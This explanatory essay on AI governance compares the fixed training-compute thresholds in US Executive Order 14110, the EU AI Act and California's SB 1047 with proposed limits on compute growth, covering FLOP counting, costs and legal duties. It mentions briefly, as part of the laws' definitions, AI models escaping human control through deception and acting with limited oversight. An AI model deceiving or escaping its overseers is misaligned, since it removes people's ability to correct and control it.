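# Why governments adopted fixed AI compute thresholds instead of limits on compute growth

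## What a compute threshold does and what a growth limit would do

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In 2023 and 2024, officials and lawmakers in three places chose a threshold of training compute above which a model's developer would have legal duties, such as reporting, testing or writing a safety plan. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set it at 10^25. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed, set it at 10^26. None of the three prohibited companies from exceeding the threshold or limited how much training compute could grow from one year to the next.

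A growth limit is easy to write down, and people had publicly proposed one before any of the three texts was final. It relies on the same quantity as the thresholds, so this section first explains how to count that quantity.

### Counting operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format AI chips use. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures hardware speed. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand A100s would need about a year at full speed to reach the American threshold, and real training runs operate well below full speed.

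For a language model there is a shortcut that does not involve the chips at all. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the standard approximation to compare open models:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training procedure works out the correction. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so for them N counts only the parameters in use.

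Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also the figure Meta reports. The model is nearly four times over the EU line and a little over a third of the way to the American one.

A company chooses N and D, at least roughly, before it commits thousands of chips to a run. It can therefore estimate compute before or during training, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. This is a large part of compute's appeal to regulators. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check how much computing a customer used without looking at the customer's model or data. They also note that a company can't easily dodge the measure, because with a given set of methods less compute means a weaker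 model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues stress that big runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, and that very few firms can make the chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to see or to withhold.

Thresholds and growth limits matter only because compute is related to what models can do, and historically that relationship has been strong. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large public database of training runs, called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities in its review of the trend up to May 2024.

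Compute is still only loosely linked to danger. It correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler grant that none of these correlations is perfect. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk, suitable as an "initial filter" to select models for closer examination. Any such filter can miss small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, for example, reached superhuman performance at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10^23 operations. The link between compute and capability has also become less certain at the frontier. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

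The claim that compute is easy to count also needs some qualification, since there was no standard method when the rules appeared. The EU's rules include compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, known as pre-training, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent. They thought the details hardly mattered while compute was growing fourfold a year, which seems right for a threshold that a company either exceeds by a wide margin or doesn't approach.

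Verifying compute is the harder problem. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Regulators can demand the real number, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the US order nor the EU Act came with an independent technical way to check it. Regulators can tolerate this when exceeding a threshold means paperwork. If exceeding it were illegal, false reports would be a bigger concern because companies would have far more to gain from them.

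### What the lines cost in 2024

Training compute also tracks cost, which helps explain whom the thresholds were likely to reach. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour, running at 40 percent efficiency. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69.4 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 FLOP and $10.4 million for 10^25. On older A100 chips, the larger run would cost $119 million before that allowance.

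These prices cover only chip time for a single run, not salaries or earlier experiments, but they give a fair idea of the gap between the two thresholds at the time. Clark estimated that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one run, while many companies, probably including the French developer Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected when it drafted the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that California's SB 1047 also used a training cost of $100 million.

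Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so the cost of reaching any fixed threshold falls. But Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 each month, a rate at which 10^25 FLOP takes less than a day.

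### Four kinds of rule

The term "compute threshold" covers rules that affect companies very differently. Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because its training compute is public and is above some thresholds but below others.

A fixed threshold is a set amount of compute above which legal duties begin. A company that carries out those duties may still train a model of any size. Llama 3.1 405B is large enough to trigger extra duties in the EU, but would have been too small to trigger any under the American order. Neither rule would have stopped Meta from training a model a hundred times larger.

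A compute cap bans training runs above a set amount of compute, however good the developer's safety work, and allows smaller runs, perhaps with a licence. No government has enacted a cap on training runs, but drafts of international agreements contain them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates eight treaty proposals and separates "strict" thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals set a strict limit on training compute, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The two lower limits would have made training Llama 3.1 405B illegal. The two proposals with the higher limit also set a regulated threshold at 10^25, so Meta could have trained the model under licence or monitoring.

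A growth limit is a cap on training compute that rises on a schedule. A company that wants to train above the current cap has to wait until it rises. Good test results do not shorten the wait, but nobody has to persuade a regulator to raise the cap.

A relative threshold moves with the frontier, for example by staying at one tenth of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) sketches how this could work. A regulator would identify the largest model at the start of a three-month period, then require additional reporting or transparency for every model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute. In July 2024, the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was well above that. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, at an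 estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the next review, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a new model trained with the same compute as Llama 3.1 405B would not have been covered.

Relative thresholds and growth limits are easy to confuse because both change over time. A relative threshold rises as companies train bigger models, which they may do as fast as they like, whereas a growth limit rises on a set schedule and companies must stay below it. Officials can also change a fixed threshold. The European Commission can change the EU figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out, does not need full approval by Parliament. Even then, companies above the new threshold may keep increasing their compute.

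### A growth limit in numbers

The formula for a growth limit is

C(t) = C0 × 10^(rt),

where C0 is the largest run the rule permits at the start, t is the number of years since then, and r is the permitted growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs) per year. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed r = 0.2. Since 10^0.2 is about 1.58, the ceiling rises 58 percent a year and doubles every 18 months.

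Suppose the limit had started from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. After three years, the ceiling would have risen by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four, to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It would pass 10^26 FLOP when 10^(0.2t) = 5, after about 3.5 years, in September 2026.

For comparison, Epoch AI measured growth at the frontier of about fourfold a year from 2018 to May 2024, which is r ≈ 0.6. Here is the same starting point at both rates:

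| Years after March 2023 | Ceiling at 0.2 OOMs a year | Fourfold growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

At fourfold growth, the largest run passes 10^26 after about 14 months. By the third year, it is 16 times larger than the limit would allow. Llama 3.1 405B would have been a borderline case. On the day Meta released it, the ceiling would have been about 3.7 × 10^25, slightly below the model's 3.8 × 10^25, and that difference is well within the error of the GPT-4 estimate.

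The right-hand column illustrates what would happen if a historical trend continued, and actual growth has followed it only loosely. Grok-3, the earliest model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26, came 23 months after GPT-4 rather than the 14 months the trend implies, though it was larger than the fourfold curve implies for that date. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, less than half the table's figure for March of that year. Developers keep most of these numbers secret, so larger runs may exist. But companies can also choose to change how fast they increase training compute. GPT-5 took less of it than its predecessor GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes partly to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, the stage after the main run.

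The result depends on the starting point as well as the growth rate. Nardo started the curve lower, at 10^24 FLOP for 2022, which would have delayed a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 until 2029. A government that wanted a less strict rule could have started higher or picked a larger r. A growth limit requires choosing two numbers instead of one, but it counts the same operations as a fixed threshold.

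OpenAI also suggested in 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their compute grew. The idea was therefore public months before the first of the three texts was final, but no government adopted it.

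## What each legal text required above its threshold

The three texts set similar thresholds but impose very different duties above them. A company above the American threshold had to answer the government's questions. A company above the European one must also test its model, reduce the risks it finds and keep the model secure. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

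| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; 10^20 per second for computing clusters | 10^25 | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 and $10 million |
| Unit | Integer or floating-point operations | Floating-point operations, added up across all stages of training | Integer or floating-point operations, and dollars |
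| Who is covered | Companies developing such models or intending to; owners of large clusters | Providers that place such models on the EU market | Developers of such models; operators of large clusters |
| Main duty | Report on training, security and test results | Notify, test, mitigate risks, report incidents, secure the model | Safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk |
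| Penalty | None stated in section 4.2 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30%; damages; court orders |
| Updating clause | Commerce Department, "as needed on a regular basis" | European Commission, "when necessary" | State agency, every year from 2027 |
| Fate | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |

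### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

The American threshold is in section 4.2 of the order, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The full wording is in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

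The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines that term mostly by what the model can do. It means a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

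A company can't apply a definition like that to a model it has not trained yet. The order therefore told the Secretary to define technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the order used temporary conditions based on compute, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counted integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not have avoided the rule by switching number formats.

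For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. At the prices Clark estimated in March 2024, a training run of that size cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory might afford. Even this threshold was too high to cover AlphaFold 2.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
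- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Until NIST, the government's standards agency, published guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

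Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained nothing. This duty applied to any cluster in a single data center that had fast enough internal networking and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 320,000 A100 chips. At 40 percent efficiency, such a cluster would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

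The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, again using 10^26 as the temporary threshold. The rules would also have required providers to stop foreign resellers from selling their services unless the resellers reported such training. This reseller provision is the closest section 4.2 comes to a ban.

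Commerce collected information under the order through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would have told the department about any run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company would have had to keep filing until it had nothing to report for seven quarters in a row.

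The proposal settled some points that the order had left open. It defined training to include fine-tuning, and it counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, the convention behind the factor of 6 in C = 6ND. Commerce planned a separate survey for biological models. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

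With six months' notice of every large run, the government would have had much of the information it needed to administer a growth limit. But section 4.2 does not let Commerce reject a company's safety measures, delay a run or ask for a smaller one.

The rule had still not been finalised in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, explains that a later order required agencies to review everything done under the revoked one, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

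### The Defense Production Act

A president can't impose duties on private companies by announcement alone, so the reporting rules needed authority from a statute. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense.

Commerce relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as quoted in the Federal Register. The president may also require reports, inspect a company's records and property, and take sworn testimony. The president may use these powers only as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, but the section expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and energy production as well as the military.

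The department justified applying this to AI by arguing that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that the largest models could improve their products. It added that rival countries are integrating such models into their own defenses. The department concluded that the government needs to know which American companies are building these models, and whether the models are reliable and secure enough for defense work. It said the government also needs the results of tests for dangerous abilities, because an enemy might use those abilities against the United States.

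This seems a fair reading of a very broad provision, though it stretches the usual practice. The Commerce Department says most of its industrial surveys cover subjects such as employment, supply chains and finances. A quarterly reporting duty with no fixed end that covers safety tests on general-purpose models goes well beyond that. A lawyer for the companies could argue that Commerce was using a power to collect information to run a safety regime. A lawyer for the government could answer that the companies had to disclose their tests but were never told to change anything, and that the wording of section 705 does not limit the government to questions about factories.

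Section 705 of the Act could not have supported a limit on training runs, because a power to require reports does not include a power to forbid the activity being reported. The best candidate for supporting a limit is section 101, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. The government could have argued that chips are materials, that data centers are facilities, that the section lets the president attach conditions, and that preventing a dangerous training run protects homeland security.

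The case against is stronger. Allocation normally means sending scarce goods to the defense work that needs them, whereas a growth limit would keep chips out of large runs without giving them to anyone else. Section 101 also bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the market unless the president first finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs can't be met otherwise. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. A limit on compute growth would probably be such a decision, because compute is the largest AI companies' main investment, and the Act does not mention such a limit.

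Commerce's own reasons for collecting the information would have made it even harder to defend a limit on the growth of these models under the same statute. The department wanted the information partly to decide whether it should "stimulate development" of the models so that the defense industry would have enough of them.

The order used only the power to demand information, so no court had to decide any of this. Still, the weak legal basis plausibly explains why a White House that wanted to act quickly, without Congress, chose reporting. It can't explain the other two texts, because the European Parliament and the California legislature were writing new law and did not depend on an American statute from 1950.

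### The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". EU law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, but the company can rebut this presumption by showing that its model does not.

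The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the introductory text that sets out the reasons for the law, explains "high impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal category therefore depends on what the best models can do at the time, while the number used to detect it stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it. The recital calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and describes 10^25 as an initial threshold.

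The recital also sets out the EU's broad way of counting compute, which includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. A developer that uses a lot of compute to have one model write training material for another must therefore count that compute.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Notice can be due before the model meets the condition because, according to *Recital 112* (as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), training takes considerable planning and providers allocate the compute in advance.

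When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's 2025 guidelines narrow the grounds by requiring the provider to base its case on the model's capabilities. A company whose 10^25 FLOP training run produced a mediocre model could therefore, in principle, escape the classification.

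The Commission can also place a model in the class when its compute is below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
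- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it after six months, but must give new reasons. Because of these provisions, the EU rules can cover a small, efficient model trained with less compute than the threshold and, in principle, exempt a large one above it.

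*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists four duties for providers. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise in the EU from developing, selling or using it. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or by satisfying the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

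These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's memo *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

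That last power could hurt a developer badly, but it concerns access to the EU market. The European Commission explains that the rules apply to providers that place general-purpose models on that market, wherever they are based. A provider can lose access to European customers because its model is dangerous, but not because the model is too large or used ten times as much compute as the one before.

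*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and simplified how its rules apply. The threshold for the presumption is still 10^25 FLOP.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, which never became law, would have gone well beyond reporting. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The developer would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

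The bill's threshold was a total number of operations, although lawyers sometimes described it as a rate. The legal blog Inside Global Tech gave it as 10^26 operations per second, which would be a million times the speed of the computing clusters that the bill also regulated.

Many developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone train the models further, so SB 1047 had to specify who would be responsible for a fine-tuned model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on all the duties of its developer. A copy fine-tuned with less compute could still have counted as a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer's safety plan would have had to address the risk that others would modify the model in dangerous ways.

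Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of every derivative under the developer's control. The shutdown requirement would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for the risk of "critical harm", what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. Senior staff had to make sure employees followed the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted version and give the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

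"Critical harm" meant disasters on a large scale:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

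The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. After release, the developer had to undergo an outside audit every year from 2026, submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill protected employees who reported dangers to the state. Companies that ran large clusters had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the resources those customers used.

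The Attorney General could have sued over a violation. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that had only just passed the cost test, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The court could also have awarded damages and issued orders to the developer. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how closely it had followed the protocol, and how both compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models.

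So if a developer had violated these duties, California could have kept its model off the market, and perhaps stopped a training run through a court order. A developer that took reasonable care could have trained a model of any size.

### One training run under all three texts

Suppose all three texts were in force, with Commerce's proposed rule in its September 2024 form. An American company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell the finished model worldwide. At Clark's prices the compute costs about $139 million, before allowing for failures, so the run also exceeds SB 1047's cost threshold.

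A company planning a training run above all three thresholds would include it in a quarterly notice to the US Commerce Department up to six months before the run started. It would notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing the model would pass 10^25 floating-point operations. It would have the safety protocol and shutdown capability required by California's bill ready before training began. It would then test the model, send Commerce the results and reduce the risks covered by the EU rules. It would also decide whether California's standard of reasonable care allowed a release.

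If the run were ten times larger, the company would go through the same steps. The maximum penalty under SB 1047 would rise with the cost of the compute, and a more capable model would presumably need more safety work, but the company would need no additional permission. The requirements would also be the same whether the company's previous model used nearly as much compute or a hundredth as much. A growth limit depends on comparing a run with earlier ones, and none of the three texts includes such a comparison.

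Lawmakers had stricter designs available. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have required developers of high-compute models to get a permit before training. The paper also discusses tiered systems with a second, higher threshold that almost nobody may cross. It recommends an approach closer to what governments did, in which a threshold serves as a "filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and can be updated.

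### How officials could have changed the thresholds

All three thresholds were meant as starting values. They stayed fixed only until an official changed them, and the instructions to officials differed.

The Secretary of Commerce had the most freedom to change the threshold, because the order called for regular updates but named no criteria for them. Commerce wrote in the Federal Register that later updates might limit the number of additional companies covered, which would mean raising the threshold as training runs grow.

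The European Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, though "when necessary" leaves the timing largely to the Commission's judgment. The Commission may also add thresholds, as it explained in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, but they may call for changes in opposite directions. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch every model at that level. There is a reason to raise it if more efficient hardware lets more companies pass 10^25 with models that are no longer exceptional. The Commission explains that the threshold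 should continue to single out the most advanced models, which favors raising it, at least while the largest training runs keep growing.

California's *SB 1047* had the most demanding instructions. It would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue new regulations by January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original numbers would have stayed in force. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to enable critical harm, which would have tied the threshold to danger rather than to the compute used by the most advanced models. It would also have had to consider similar federal thresholds and consult academics, companies and open-source developers.

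But the agency could change only the compute figures. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the dollar amounts could change only through a yearly adjustment for inflation. At Clark's price for H100 time, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in March 2024, so the cost test was already the harder of the two to meet. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as in the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, $100 million would have bought about 2.9 × 10^26 by the spring of 2026. SB 1047's real threshold would therefore have risen automatically by roughly 40 percent a year as chips got cheaper.

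The cost test would also have made lowering the compute figure nearly useless. If the agency had found that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered the threshold to that level, the law still would not have covered them. A run of that size cost about $7 million in chip time, far below the $100 million minimum.

Raising the threshold by 40 percent a year would only have reduced the number of companies with duties, though the rate looks a little like the 58 percent a year in Nardo's proposal. For the same reason, nobody could have used the updating clauses to limit growth. Even if the European Commission raised the 10^25 threshold by 58 percent every year, it would need a new law to restrict the companies above it.

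The texts offer some evidence of their drafters' aims. Executive Order 14110 sought to address AI's risks "without unduly reducing its benefits" and to keep the United States in the lead. SB 1047 opened by praising California's position in AI, and it included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to give researchers and startups more access to compute. Governments with these aims would have had reasons to dislike a growth limit. But laws often begin with such statements, and neither text mentions a growth limit, even to reject it. Officials could have written the same provisions whether they had decided against a growth limit or never heard of the idea.

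## The drafting record and the reasons officials gave

Drafts, negotiating papers and letters show more of the thinking behind the thresholds than the finished laws do. However, a senator defending his own bill gives a reason he is willing to state in public, and he may have others. A researcher defending the same threshold a year later may have a better argument than anyone had at the time, but it is weak evidence of why a government chose that threshold.

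### Where 10^26 came from

Three months before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) examined how a regulator could identify dangerous models before anyone had trained them. Its 24 authors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They had no "definite recommendation", because nobody could reliably predict whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. One simple option was to cover every foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP.

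They liked this option because it is simple and objective, and because a developer can work out in advance whether a run will exceed the threshold. They also estimated that the compute for such a run would cost close to $100 million or more, so the rules would fall on companies that could afford to comply. They suggested explicitly exempting everything below 10^26 so that university groups and small developers would know the rules did not apply to them. But they offered no evidence that danger begins at 10^26. As far as they could tell, no broadly capable model yet had the capabilities they feared, so they had no dangerous model to calibrate the number against.

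Anderljung and colleagues also considered lowering the threshold by a formula as new models did better on standard benchmarks, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. They listed avoiding large jumps in capability between generations among the stricter standards that frontier models might need. They did not develop this idea, and it concerns capability rather than compute, but a rule against large jumps resembles a growth limit. The idea appeared in the executive summary, the part a busy official was most likely to read.

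The order cites no source for its number. Its drafters very probably knew the paper, which CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* called the main existing proposal for regulating frontier AI. But 10^26 is also the first power of ten above GPT-4's estimated training compute, so anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models would have chosen it without the paper.

There is better evidence that the White House wanted a threshold above existing models. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Most of these applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the current frontier. A year later, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported that people who had drafted rules with compute thresholds called the thresholds an imperfect starting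 point for separating the best current systems from the next generation. No publicly available model had reached 10^26 by then.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published in the same month as the order, suggested a lower threshold, starting at the compute used for GPT-4 or Claude 2. The White House chose a figure about five times GPT-4's compute.

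Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in a March 2025 interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. He was describing the policy as a whole, not explaining the choice of the 10^26 threshold. The administration had ended two months earlier, and a former official has some reason to present modest rules as groundwork. Still, the remark fits a threshold that required nothing of any model on the market.

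If officials wanted early warning of the next generation of AI models, a reporting threshold was enough. They would have needed a growth limit only if they had already concluded that the next generation should arrive later, and nothing in this part of the record suggests that they had.

### The European Parliament before compute thresholds

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring or policing. It barely addressed models that could perform a wide range of tasks. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that gap hard to ignore. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

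Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act answered the letter in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They wrote that AI was progressing faster and less predictably than policymakers had expected. They shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". Instead of a pause, they promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act, and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to convene a global summit. They also asked companies to take more responsibility and be more open with regulators, and other countries, including non-democratic ones, to show restraint.

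This is the clearest case in the European record of lawmakers considering the pace of AI development. The signatories included Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache, who were best placed to write a limit on AI development into the law. They had read a public request for a six-month pause and declined it without explaining why rules were better. A growth limit, unlike a pause, would have let training runs keep getting larger.

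The position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 contained no compute threshold. Cornelia Kutterer traces the negotiations in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, published within weeks of the final deal. Parliament's text would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* explained that developers would also have had to register each model in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would have had to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they trained on.

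The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, also lobbied the negotiators. In its July 2023 recommendations, it asked them to keep the definition of general-purpose AI broad enough to include systems that can act in the world or plan over long periods (Future of Life Institute, 2023). This request concerned which systems the law should cover rather than how quickly companies could build them.

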